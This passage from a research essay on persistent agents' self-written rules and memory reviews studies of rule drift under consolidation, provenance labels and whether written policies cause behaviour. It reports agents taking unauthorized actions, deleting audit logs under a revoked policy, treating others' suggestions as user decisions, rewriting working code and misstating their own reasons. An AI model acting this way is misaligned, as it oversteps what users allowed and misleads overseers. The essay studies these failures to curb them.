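If the June version of the deletion rule is too weak, the user can restore the January version, but Tallam argues that this may come too late. His account, which he calls layered mutability, describes five layers of a persistent agent that can change: its original training, the later training that shapes its defaults, its written self-description, its memory, and any further changes to its weights. People can easily read and restore the self-description. They can also read the memory, but it is harder to judge how much each entry influences the agent, and changes to weights are harder still to inspect. A change in the self-description affects what the agent stores, so the longer the change stays in place, the less the user can undo by restoring the old version. Tallam calls this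 the ratchet problem.

His experiment with the careful and decisive self-descriptions had four conditions. A judge model scored each agent's answers from 1 to 7 for decisiveness and for how well they matched the agent's self-description at the time.

| Self-description | Stored memories | Decisiveness | Match with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
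| Decisive | Gathered while decisive | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Gathered while decisive | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam summarizes the result with a hysteresis ratio, a term from physics for a system that does not return to its starting state when the original conditions return. It divides the shift that remains by the full shift:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the text fully restored the behavior, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it had no effect on the behavior. Here the agent's self-description was careful again, but its answers no longer matched it well.

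The experiment was small (five tasks and one small model), and it lacked a fifth condition in which an agent with the careful self-description gathered memories from the same conversations. Those conversations all pushed toward decisiveness. In one, the user asked the agent to remember that for this team "speed and momentum matter more than completeness." A careful agent might have stored that request too and become more decisive as a result. If such an agent had scored 5.4, the temporary change of self-description would account for none of the remaining shift. If it had scored 2.5, the change would account for 2.9 of the 3.4 points. The ratio of 0.68 therefore shows that memories can keep behavior away from its starting point, but not that the edited self-description caused the agent to store those memories.

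A later pilot by Tallam tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, and used a computer instead of a judge to measure the difference in meaning between answers. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the memories were fifty general technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared beforehand, so the edited self-description could not have influenced them. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lingering effect of the edit from the effect of adding any text to the context.

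Suppose the agent worked under the weak June rule for a month and wrote "Cleared the old logs without asking, no complaints." Restoring the January rule leaves that line in the file, where it still counts as a precedent.

### What repeated rewriting does

Many agents periodically consolidate their notes by having a model reread them and replace them with a shorter set. Some do this offline, between sessions. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version. After a set number of sessions, a model takes a group of notes, looks up the original records behind them, and writes new notes that replace the whole group. Anything left out of the new notes is gone from the active memory. A rule therefore stays in active memory only if the model includes it at every consolidation, and its wording may change each time.

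The loss can happen in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent scored 66.7 percent on a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. At step 61 the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and the agent's score fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it scored without notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. They also describe a slower tendency, brevity bias, in which repeated revision turns specific instructions into short, generic ones. Brevity bias tends to produce lines like the June version of the deletion rule.

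*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes more gradual damage. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without any memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds of revision. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 53 percent of the puzzles by the tenth round. Both cases used the same information, so the difference came from how the model rewrote its lessons.

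Stronger agents with full control of their memory had a milder version of the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent with no memory, peaked at 80 percent, and fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48 percent, so its notes still helped at the end, though less than at its peak.

One cause the researchers identify is that each revision tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, so its scope drifts. For example, "Ask before deleting from the shared folder" and "Ask before deploying on a Friday" might become "Ask before risky operations," which covers many more cases but no longer clearly covers a routine cleanup of the shared folder.

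*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to a study of single entries over many rewrites. Liu and Zhao checked whether memories still had the right timing and the right status, such as planned, uncertain or completed. In one example, a woman's hope of founding a sports academy became a statement that she was building one. The share of memories with the wrong status rose from 16 percent after the first extraction to 78 percent by the fourth round for Google's Gemma model, and from 12 to 93 percent for a Qwen model. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so the rewriting may not have caused the whole increase. In a rule, the same kind of error could turn "The user is considering letting me delete old builds without asking" into permission to delete them.

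Rewriting can also change whose rule it appears to be. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 49 combinations of model and memory system conversations in which someone other than the user made a claim or suggestion that the user never accepted. In 48 of the 49, the system recorded at least some of these as if they were the user's facts, decisions or standing rules. The systems dropped 74 percent of the claims and suggestions, but gave about two-thirds of the rest authority they should not have had. For example, if an agent once suggested a weekly deletion of old builds, its memory could later record that suggestion as the user's decision.

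These experiments all tracked facts, lessons or suggestions, and none tracked a standing rule that an agent had written for itself. There is no strong reason to expect such rules to be preserved better. A short rule might change less than a detailed lesson because there is less to compress, but instructions about how to work were among the first things to disappear from summaries of long sessions.

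Consolidation can work well when a system is trained for it or keeps the originals. Ye and colleagues trained their model by rewarding it for new notes that helped an agent finish tasks. The agent then succeeded on 41 percent of simulated science tasks, 7 points more than with the best alternative, using a twelfth of the memory. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent's final recall was 76 percent when it rewrote its notes and 14 percent when it didn't. Recall was still 60 percent when 40 percent of the details contained deliberate errors. Rewriting therefore often helps agents remember facts, but a commitment also depends on exact conditions, which a rewrite can lose while preserving the gist.

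### Keeping the original wording

The simplest remedy is to stop rewriting entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this by limiting how GPT-5.4 could update its notes on a set of puzzles.

| What the model could do with its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
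| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting whole notes helped, while editing them did harm. This suggests that an agent should replace a standing rule openly, by deleting it and writing a new one, rather than reword it during a cleanup. *Agentic Context Engineering* recommends a similar approach. Its system stores each piece of advice as a separate numbered item and uses ordinary software, not a language model, to merge new items into the list.

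A log that the agent can only add to has the opposite weakness, because it preserves rules that should no longer apply. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with such logs did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while agents that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. Marking an old entry as invalid isn't always enough. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored revoked policies, including one that let an agent delete audit logs after 24 hours, alongside their replacements in five memory systems. Two of the systems returned both versions when the agent asked an ordinary question, and they always ranked the revoked one higher. The agent received the text without the mark, so it couldn't tell which policy was current, and it took the unsafe action in more than two-fifths of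 trials. Checking each entry's status when the agent read it filtered out revoked entries wherever the system made their status visible, or where the two versions openly conflicted.

### Storing the source, scope and reason

An entry can also carry information about where it came from. Zhan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this. When memories had neither a source nor a label, seven models acted without the user's authorization in 50 percent of cases. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered the rate only to 41 percent. A separate label stating what the memory could authorize lowered it to 6 percent, and using both lowered it to 3 percent. In a test of a complete system that assigned the labels automatically, unauthorized actions fell from 17 percent to zero, and success on legitimate tasks did not decline.

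Under these labels, an agent's own suggestions are not enough to authorize a protected action, which would suit self-written rules well. A harness could let an agent restrict itself freely but require the user's approval before a note gives it more freedom. The labels must also survive consolidation. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of its merging step silently dropped information about where lessons came from. The developers added an automatic test to prevent this, and their software now copies word for word any lesson the model leaves out.

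There is less evidence for storing a rule's scope and reason. The coding agent could write, "Ask before deleting files that I did not create in this session, because on 14 March I deleted test data that a colleague needed." A later session could then see that the rule is meant to protect other people's data and doesn't cover the session's own scratch files. *The Memory Trap* proposes storing each memory with its scope, and having the harness ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, but the researchers tested neither. Their results give some reason to doubt the first proposal, since agents applied even narrow notes too widely. The second looks more promising because it does not depend on how the agent reads the note.

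### Comparing a rule with its original

A system can also check a new version against its source. Liu and Zhao had three models compare proposed memories with the earlier conversation. The most thorough check kept 91 to 97 percent of the valid memories but let through 59 to 89 percent of those the conversation did not support. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and a protected original. That might catch a collapse from 18,000 tokens to 122, but it would probably miss a change from "Ask before deleting files" to "Ask after deleting files" because only one word changes.

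An agent usually has only a few standing rules, so it is practical to check each one exactly. Ordinary software can compare each rule with its original character by character and show the user any difference. This catches all drift in wording and any change in scope that results.

Detecting a change in a rule's effect requires testing the agent's behavior. Tallam recommends comparing an agent with its own earlier behavior at regular intervals. For the deletion rule, the user could save a copy of the project, ask the agent each month to free up disk space in that copy, and record whether it still asks before deleting anything.

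## Whether the written policy causes the behavior

A monthly test in a copy of the project would show whether the coding agent still asks before deleting files, but not whether it asks because of the rule or would have asked anyway.

Causal efficacy is the degree to which behavior would change if the written text changed. To measure it, a researcher changes the text, keeps everything else the same, and compares what the agent does. In the formula y = π(x, M), the model π and the task x stay fixed while the memory M becomes M′. Because a model's output is partly random, the comparison takes many runs of each version:

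effect = P(agent asks | x, M) − P(agent asks | x, M′)

A guiding policy substantially changes what the model does, while a rationalizing policy only describes or justifies what the model would have done without it.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose three users each have the rule "Always ask before deleting files" in a memory file, and their agents run on three different models. Each agent asks in 95 of 100 sessions, so the rule looks equally effective in all three sets of logs. The users then repeat the sessions without the rule, and again with the opposite rule.

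| Model | With the rule | Without it | With "Delete files without asking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 20 | 5 |
| Q | 95 | 94 | 10 |
| R | 95 | 94 | 93 |

The rule guides model P. Model Q would ask anyway, so the rule makes no difference in these sessions, but the last column shows that Q follows the file. Model R ignores the file. Removing the rule cannot distinguish Q from R, although the difference will matter as soon as the user wants a new policy. The rule might affect Q in other sessions, for example when a user is in a hurry.

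Logs from real projects have the same weakness. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files from 268 projects with the changes coding agents made in those projects. Of the 2,053 checkable instructions, agents followed 54 percent in every relevant change and 37 percent in none. The typical instruction had only three relevant changes, which makes such extremes likely, but 86 percent of instructions with at least five were still followed either always or never.

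The 54 percent may include many instructions that had no effect. For example, a file might specify four-space indentation in Python, which models normally use anyway. The instructions that agents never followed are more informative, because they suggest that stating a rule is often not enough. These results are uncertain, because Voria and colleagues checked compliance with automatically written scripts, and 27 of the 94 scripts they inspected by hand did not test the instruction correctly. McMillan's test avoids the problem of default behavior by using a code comment that no agent wrote without being told to.

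### Emptying and corrupting an agent's memory

Zhao and colleagues, the source of the formula, changed agents' memories directly. They used four existing systems in which a fixed model improves by storing experience. ExpeL gathers experience in advance, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory add to their stored experience as they work. G-Memory also shares its memory among several agents. The experiments covered 13 models and nine environments, including factual questions, competition mathematics, chores in a simulated home, and tasks on websites.

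Most of these systems store both raw, step-by-step records of past episodes and condensed lessons drawn from them, but ReasoningBank stores only lessons. The researchers altered the records and the lessons in different ways.

| Intervention | Raw records | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the steps but keep the introductory line | Delete the lessons but keep the introductory line |
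| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error tags |
| Irrelevant | Substitute records of unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, such as one about art |
| Filler | Not used | Replace the text with meaningless symbols |

The agents usually did much worse without intact and relevant raw records. When G-Memory ran on Qwen3-235B and received records from unrelated tasks, its success rate on household chores fell from 78.4 to 47.8 percent. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered the success rate from 75.4 to 47.0 percent. But replacing Qwen's lessons with meaningless symbols lowered its success rate only from 78.4 to 77.6 percent.

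Raw records might have made the lessons redundant, so the results for ReasoningBank are useful here. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, which suggests that they helped. But the agent did about as well as with the original lessons when the researchers corrupted them or replaced them with irrelevant text or symbols. The benefit may therefore have come from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contained. If so, comparing an agent that has memory with one that has none could credit a lesson with an effect that any text would have had.

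Across six Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger models succeeded more often but did not rely more on the lessons, even though each model had written its own.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons themselves, which are often vague or unsuited to the task. They examined website tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. When the agent ran on Qwen3-32B, it drifted from the user's goal in 62 to 79 percent of these failures. In the others, it relied on wrong assumptions about a page or drew a conclusion too early. In one case, a user asked how large a refund to expect for a canceled order. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent took a total from the order list and failed the task. Without the lessons, it opened the order and gave the correct amount.

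The second proposed cause is that models give lessons too little weight. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the prompt from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the input changed slightly. The lessons scored low throughout the network, while the transcript of the current task dominated the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's first few steps, the transcript would already reflect it, so a low score does not show that the agent ignored the lesson from the start.

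The third is that experience adds little on some tasks because the model's existing knowledge is enough. On one set of multi-step factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 percent with its experience intact and 63 to 65 percent under every intervention, including those on raw records.

### The same success, different behavior

Zhao and colleagues define faithful use of experience in terms of behavior, but most of their measurements are success rates. Two agents can act differently and both succeed or both fail. In the refund case, a lesson changed what the agent did, but the run would appear in a table of success rates only as another failure.

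Some of the corrupted lessons also remained readable. In the published example, the error tags replace a few words but leave intact the advice to look up an exact name to confirm someone's identity. An agent that understood and followed the damaged lesson would produce the same result as one that ignored it. This objection does not apply to the irrelevant lessons or the symbols.

Another experiment shows how poorly success can reflect behavior. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) used three lines from real instruction files that had become outdated when developers moved code. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs with each line outdated, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command pointing to a folder that no longer existed.

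| Test command in the file | Runs that used the old folder | Runs that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

The line changed the actions taken in almost every run but had no effect on success. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, and in 19 of its 40 runs its first check of the repair ran no tests. Yet in four of the eight tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs ended with the same patch, byte for byte.

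Another outdated line described how to add a component and named an old folder. Agents looked in that folder in 55 of 80 runs with the line (69 percent). They also looked there in 20 of 80 runs without it (25 percent), because they guessed the location from the project's layout. Having the line rather than nothing therefore raised the rate by about 44 percentage points.

The agents' explanations rarely showed that they were relying on the instruction file. Agents used an outdated path from their instructions in 133 runs, but mentioned the file beforehand in only two of them.

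### Written rules that do change behavior

Experiments on instruction files leave little doubt that written rules can change agents' behavior. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and files generated by the agents' own models lowered it slightly, but either change could be due to chance. The generated files also raised costs by 20 to 23 percent. The agents did follow the instructions, though. They used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, which may explain part of the gap, but agents also used uv more with a file than without one.

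In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) inspected attempts that had narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked programming skill, not information about the project. This may explain the lack of improvement. In one project, the context file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. This result is exploratory and comes from a few tasks, but such a warning could save a lot of time even if the agent fixes no more bugs.

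The largest effects come from rules that conflict with other information. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as "print" versus "logging" for status messages. They tested each pair of conventions in both directions, so a model's preference for one convention could not explain the result. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. Of their 720 choices, 90.1 percent matched the file and 4.2 percent matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, so failure to notice it does not explain why the agent followed the file. Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those rewrites broke the project's original tests.

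Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's general instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. With the outdated file still in place, 91.4 percent of choices now matched the code. This is strong evidence that the sentence caused the change, because it was the only difference. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Mohammadi and colleagues compared a good written standard, a bad one and none at all. Agents chose the better way of writing the code 100 percent of the time with the good standard, 0 percent with the bad one and 33 percent with none. So they behaved somewhat like model P in the example above.

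Xu and Wu think agents favored the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority to protect against malicious text in web pages and files. An agent may therefore give a self-written rule more weight if the harness loads it with the instructions than if the agent has to open a notes file to find it.

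### How much of compliance is due to the rule?

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 29 checks to measure how often six models respected preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files, that users had expressed in earlier coding sessions.

| What the agent had | Preferences respected |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by a system called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in the prompt | 54.0% |
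| All the rules, in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with automatic checks | 70.1% |

The agents followed almost a third of the preferences without knowing about them. Putting all the rules in the prompt raised compliance by about 23 points, to 55 percent. Adding automatic checks that compared the agent's work with each rule as it worked raised compliance 16 points above the level reached with the relevant rules alone. At least some of that gain depends on the checking software and not on how well the agent follows text.

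Agents also differ in how they respond to the same rules. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file containing two rules that conflicted on some tasks. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add idempotency keys, which prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. The other three followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex scored 100 percent with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. Each agent did each task only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

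### Are specific rules the ones that work?

Specific directives and permissions may change behavior where vague lessons often do not, which would reconcile these findings with those of Zhao and colleagues. A test command specifies exactly what to type, and Sonnet copied the outdated one in full in 35 of 40 runs. By contrast, one of ExpeL's lessons is to refine a search with contextual qualifiers if it keeps returning the wrong information, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that general project overviews did not help agents find the relevant files sooner, although agents used the tools named in the same documents as the overviews.

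But much of the apparent conflict arises because studies measured different outcomes. When researchers measured both success and whether the agent took the action a text called for, even very specific instructions had little effect on success.

| Text | Change in the action | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated test command instead of the correct one (Mehtiyev and colleagues) | Use of the old folder rose from 0 to 98% | None |
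| Developers' instruction files (Gloaguen and colleagues) | More use of uv and other named tools | 2.4 points higher, within chance |
| Project guides, including a warning about slow tests (Khatri) | Claude Code's full test runs fell from 3.7 to 2.4 in one project | Claude Code's pass rate was 53% without guides and 56% with them, across all projects |
| Rules learned from user corrections, with checks (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna's violations fell from 99.8 to 34.7% | Score went from 77.4 to 77.2 |

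If Zhao and colleagues had tested these texts by success rate alone, they would probably have found little effect. Their results on lessons are therefore weaker evidence that agents ignore the text than they first appear. Still, success rates fell sharply when the researchers altered raw records, so the measure can detect some effects. Raw records contain worked examples of how to finish a task, which affect success more directly than a rule about where to run tests.

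Specificity is also not enough by itself. In the third case that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, an outdated line named an exact file, but no agent went to that location in 84 runs. None of the bugs required the file, so the line was never relevant to a decision. Some specific rules fail even when they are relevant. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that a reminder, a quotation of the rule or one round of feedback raised compliance with disclosure and verification rules to between 77 and 100 percent. The same measures did not work for rules that required agents to refuse a task or hand it to a person, and therefore had to overcome the agents' tendency to finish it.

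But vague text can have large effects. The broad permissions in *The Memory Trap* led agents to skip checks they would otherwise have made, and Tallam's description of an agent as brief and decisive changed its answers to every kind of question he tried. Both texts encouraged behavior that was not the model's default, though neither named a particular command.

A better explanation is that a text changes behavior when it applies to a choice the agent faces, favors an option the model would not otherwise choose, and meets no stronger opposing influence. Specific wording helps because it makes the choice easier to recognize. Permissions help because they let the agent skip a step, such as asking the user, before finishing the task.

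None of these experiments tested specificity by itself. Researchers could test it by writing the same lesson in two ways, such as "Be thoughtful about other people's data" and "Ask before deleting files you did not create," and counting how often the agent asks before deleting under each version. They would need to load both versions in the same position and use tasks in which the agent seldom asks without a rule. If the two versions had similar effects, that would be evidence against the explanation based on specificity.

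### Stated reasons that misdescribe choices

An agent can also write a policy that misdescribes its own behavior. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models gave for their choices with reasons inferred from those choices. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences, as opposed to stated ones.

The models chose between two drugs, public policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, each rated low, medium or high. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a weight β to each attribute from the model's choices on 400 problems and used 100 new problems for the comparison. The log-odds of choosing option B are the sum of β × d over the attributes, where d is B's advantage in levels, plus a term for a preference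 between first and second position.

Suppose a model's choices between drugs imply these weights:

| Attribute | Weight β | B's advantage d | Support for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Efficacy | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Adherence | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Durability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.9, which corresponds to an 87 percent chance of choosing B. Safety contributes the most, so it is the inferred reason for choosing B. If the model's stated reason is "efficacy," it does not match the inferred reason, even though efficacy has the largest weight in general.

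Across four families of models, the fitted weights predicted 80 percent of choices on new problems, but the stated reason matched the inferred one only 61 percent of the time. The match rate ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. When the researchers replaced durability with packaging symmetry, models named symmetry as the main reason in only 0.3 percent of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

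These figures may overstate the gap. The fitted weights got a fifth of the choices wrong, so some of the inferred reasons are probably wrong too, and two attributes may matter almost equally. But other work also supports the existence of a gap. Freedman and Toni cite a 2025 comparison by Gu and colleagues that found substantial differences between stated and revealed preferences. They also cite a comparison by Rozen and colleagues in which how consistent a model's values appeared depended heavily on how the researchers asked about them.

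An agent's mistaken explanation of its own choice can have lasting effects if the agent saves it in a memory file. Suppose a coding agent picks library C because the user mentioned it first, then writes, "I choose libraries for their reliability." The note misdescribes that choice, but in a later session the agent may read it, compare the libraries' reliability and choose A. The policy would then be guiding the agent's behavior, even though it began as a rationalization.

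### How to show that a policy is a rationalization

Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the policy explains the choice made before it was written and whether it affects later choices. To test the earlier choice, they could rerun the original session many times without the note, changing one thing at a time. If the agent still chose C when they made C less reliable, but switched when they listed A first, then the order of the libraries determined the choice and the stated policy did not explain it.

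Researchers could also change the record of what the agent chose. They would give some new sessions a log in which the agent picked C, give others the same log with A as its choice, and ask each session to write down the policy behind the choice. If the agent wrote "I choose libraries for their reliability" when the log showed C and "I choose libraries for their speed" when it showed A, it would be fitting the policy to the recorded choice.

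To test whether the note affects later choices, researchers would run the same tasks with the original note, without it, with a note favoring speed instead of reliability, and with an unrelated note of the same length. The unrelated note is a placebo, which is needed in light of ReasoningBank's results. The researchers would record which library the agent chose, what it checked first, and whether the program worked. They would need about 80 sessions per group to distinguish a 60 percent rate of choosing the more reliable library from an 80 percent rate.

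In some tasks, the note should disagree with the model's usual choice. If the most reliable library is always the one the user mentions first, an agent that follows its note will behave the same as one that ignores it. If an agent keeps choosing the first library whatever the note says, its note is a rationalization. If only the note favoring speed changes the agent's choices, the agent is like model Q, and its original note was unnecessary on those tasks but may matter on others.

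## Written decision rules and priority lists as a remedy for inconsistent choices

Some forms of rule prevent inconsistent choices better than others. For example, an agent with the rule "use the more reliable library" can still choose inconsistently if its judgment of reliability varies.

A priority list ranks the agent's concerns and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. Mathematicians call the resulting ranking of options a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way. A numerical trade-off gives each concern a weight and adds up the scores, so a large advantage on one concern can make up for a small disadvantage on another. A past-choices rule restricts what the agent may choose now according to what it turned down earlier, without ranking any concerns.

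| Rule | Example | What it guarantees if followed exactly | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority list | "Choose the more secure library, and break ties by speed." | A single ranking, so no cycles | A fixed score on each concern |
| Numerical trade-off | "Score = 0.6 × security + 0.4 × speed." | A single ranking, so no cycles | Fixed scores and weights |
| Past-choices rule | "Never choose anything worse than an option I turned down." | The agent never ends up with less than it could have kept | A record of rejected options |

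### A cycle that a priority list breaks

Suppose a coding agent rates three libraries from 1 to 3 on three qualities.

| Library | Security | Speed | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without a rule, the agent picks whichever library is better on two of the three qualities. This seemingly sensible method produces circular preferences: B beats A on security and documentation, C beats B on security and speed, and A beats C on speed and documentation. These are the preferences that cost the agent a dollar per trade in the money pump.

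Now the agent writes, "Choose the more secure library. Break ties by speed, then by documentation." Under this rule, C beats both A and B, and B beats A. The rule removes the cycle by changing only the choice between A and C.

No priority list can produce a cycle while the scores stay fixed. Suppose X beats Y and Y beats Z. On the first concern where the three don't all tie, X scores at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, so X scores above Z and beats it. This holds for any order of concerns, so, as in the money pump, removing the cycle doesn't determine which ranking to keep. A list that starts with speed ranks the libraries A, C, B, and one that starts with documentation ranks them B, A, C.

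A weighted score avoids cycles because it ranks every library on a single scale. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C scores 2.3, B scores 1.9 and A scores 1.8. With equal weights, all three tie.

The two kinds of rule differ more when outcomes are uncertain. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for the second bar. An agent that strictly puts avoiding data loss above saving money has similar preferences. It would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing data, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance. A trader could therefore charge it $5 for almost nothing. Gustafsson considers this close to pure exploitation, though he allows that the case against it may be weaker than the case against an ordinary money pump. An agent that priced data loss at $10,000 would pay at most one cent to remove the one-in-a-million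 chance.

### Two readings of one priority

A language model often has to work out the scores again in each session, and "more secure" has more than one reasonable meaning.

| Library | Known flaws | Days to fix a reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 20 |

From most to least secure, the libraries rank C, B, A if security means having the fewest known flaws, and A, B, C if it means having developers who fix flaws fastest. Either reading is consistent by itself. But suppose the agent counts known flaws in its first two sessions, and so moves from A to B and then to C. Before the third session, a user complains about a flaw that nobody fixed for weeks. The agent now compares C with A by repair time and returns to A, even though it has followed "security first" every time.

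The way someone describes a situation can also change how a model applies its values. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote descriptions of difficult decisions without changing the facts. For example, they described "a post with harmful ideology" either as unsafe for people or as a contested idea that raised an open debate. An agent whose first priority is protecting users might remove the post under the first description and keep it under the second.

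Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rewriting the descriptions changed 28.6 percent of decisions on average. Descriptions that stressed particular values changed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, compared with 18 to 22 percent for ordinary paraphrases. The researchers wrote the new descriptions to favor whichever option the model had not chosen, so everyday differences in wording would probably change fewer decisions. Existing methods for making models more objective or stable, including some that used only prompts, made the problem worse, but stating values in the prompt reduced it. This is mildly encouraging for priority lists, which state values instead of just urging the agent to be consistent.

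Even when a rule is always read the same way, it can still lead to cyclic choices if it ignores small differences. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker prefers the sweeter cup if they can taste the difference, and otherwise prefers less sugar. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. So they choose one lump over two, two over three, and three over one. The rule "choose the more secure library, or the faster one if they are about equally secure" can produce the same kind of cycle.

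Sorting libraries into fixed security grades would prevent this, because if A and B have the same grade, and B and C have the same grade, then A and C do too. The boundaries between grades would be somewhat arbitrary, so two nearly identical libraries can get different grades. It would also help for an agent to save the definition and the scores with the rule, because a definition like "Security means the number of unfixed flaws in the public database on 14 March" leaves much less for a later session to reinterpret.

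### Options that the agent cannot rank

Priority lists and numerical trade-offs assume that the agent is willing to rank everything. Expected utility theory makes the same assumption in its completeness axiom, under which an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent may do neither, which philosophers call a preferential gap.

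Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from an inability to choose. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it gains a dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

Suppose a coding agent has written a readable program, A, and could replace it with B, which is faster but harder to read. The agent has no preference between A and B. A third version, A−, is the same as A except that its error messages are slightly less helpful. The agent prefers A to A−, but the difference is so small that it also has no preference between A− and B.

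On Monday, a user suggests replacing A with B, and the agent agrees because it has no preference between them. On Thursday, someone suggests replacing B with A−. The agent has no preference between these either, so it may agree again and end up with A−, although it could have kept A. If it tosses a coin for each decision, it ends up with A− a quarter of the time.

Under Thornley's remedy, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it previously turned down. On Thursday, the agent remembers that it gave up A, so it keeps B rather than switching to A−, which is worse than A. This requires no sacrifice, because the agent never preferred A− to B.

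The policy depends on the agent's past choices, which its weights do not record. Suppose two agents with identical weights both have B on Thursday. One gave up A to get it, while the other has had B from the start. The first should refuse A−, but the second may accept it. Neither the weights nor Thursday's options distinguish the two agents, so the first can follow the policy across sessions only if it has a record of Monday's choice. A priority list doesn't need such a record because it gives both agents the same answer.

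Ordinary notes may not be enough, because a note such as "Switched to the faster version" omits what the agent gave up. A better note would add, "Turned down the readable version with full error messages." The record need not grow forever. If the agent has turned down both A and a worse option, A−, it can drop A− from the list, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A.

### When the past-choices rule works

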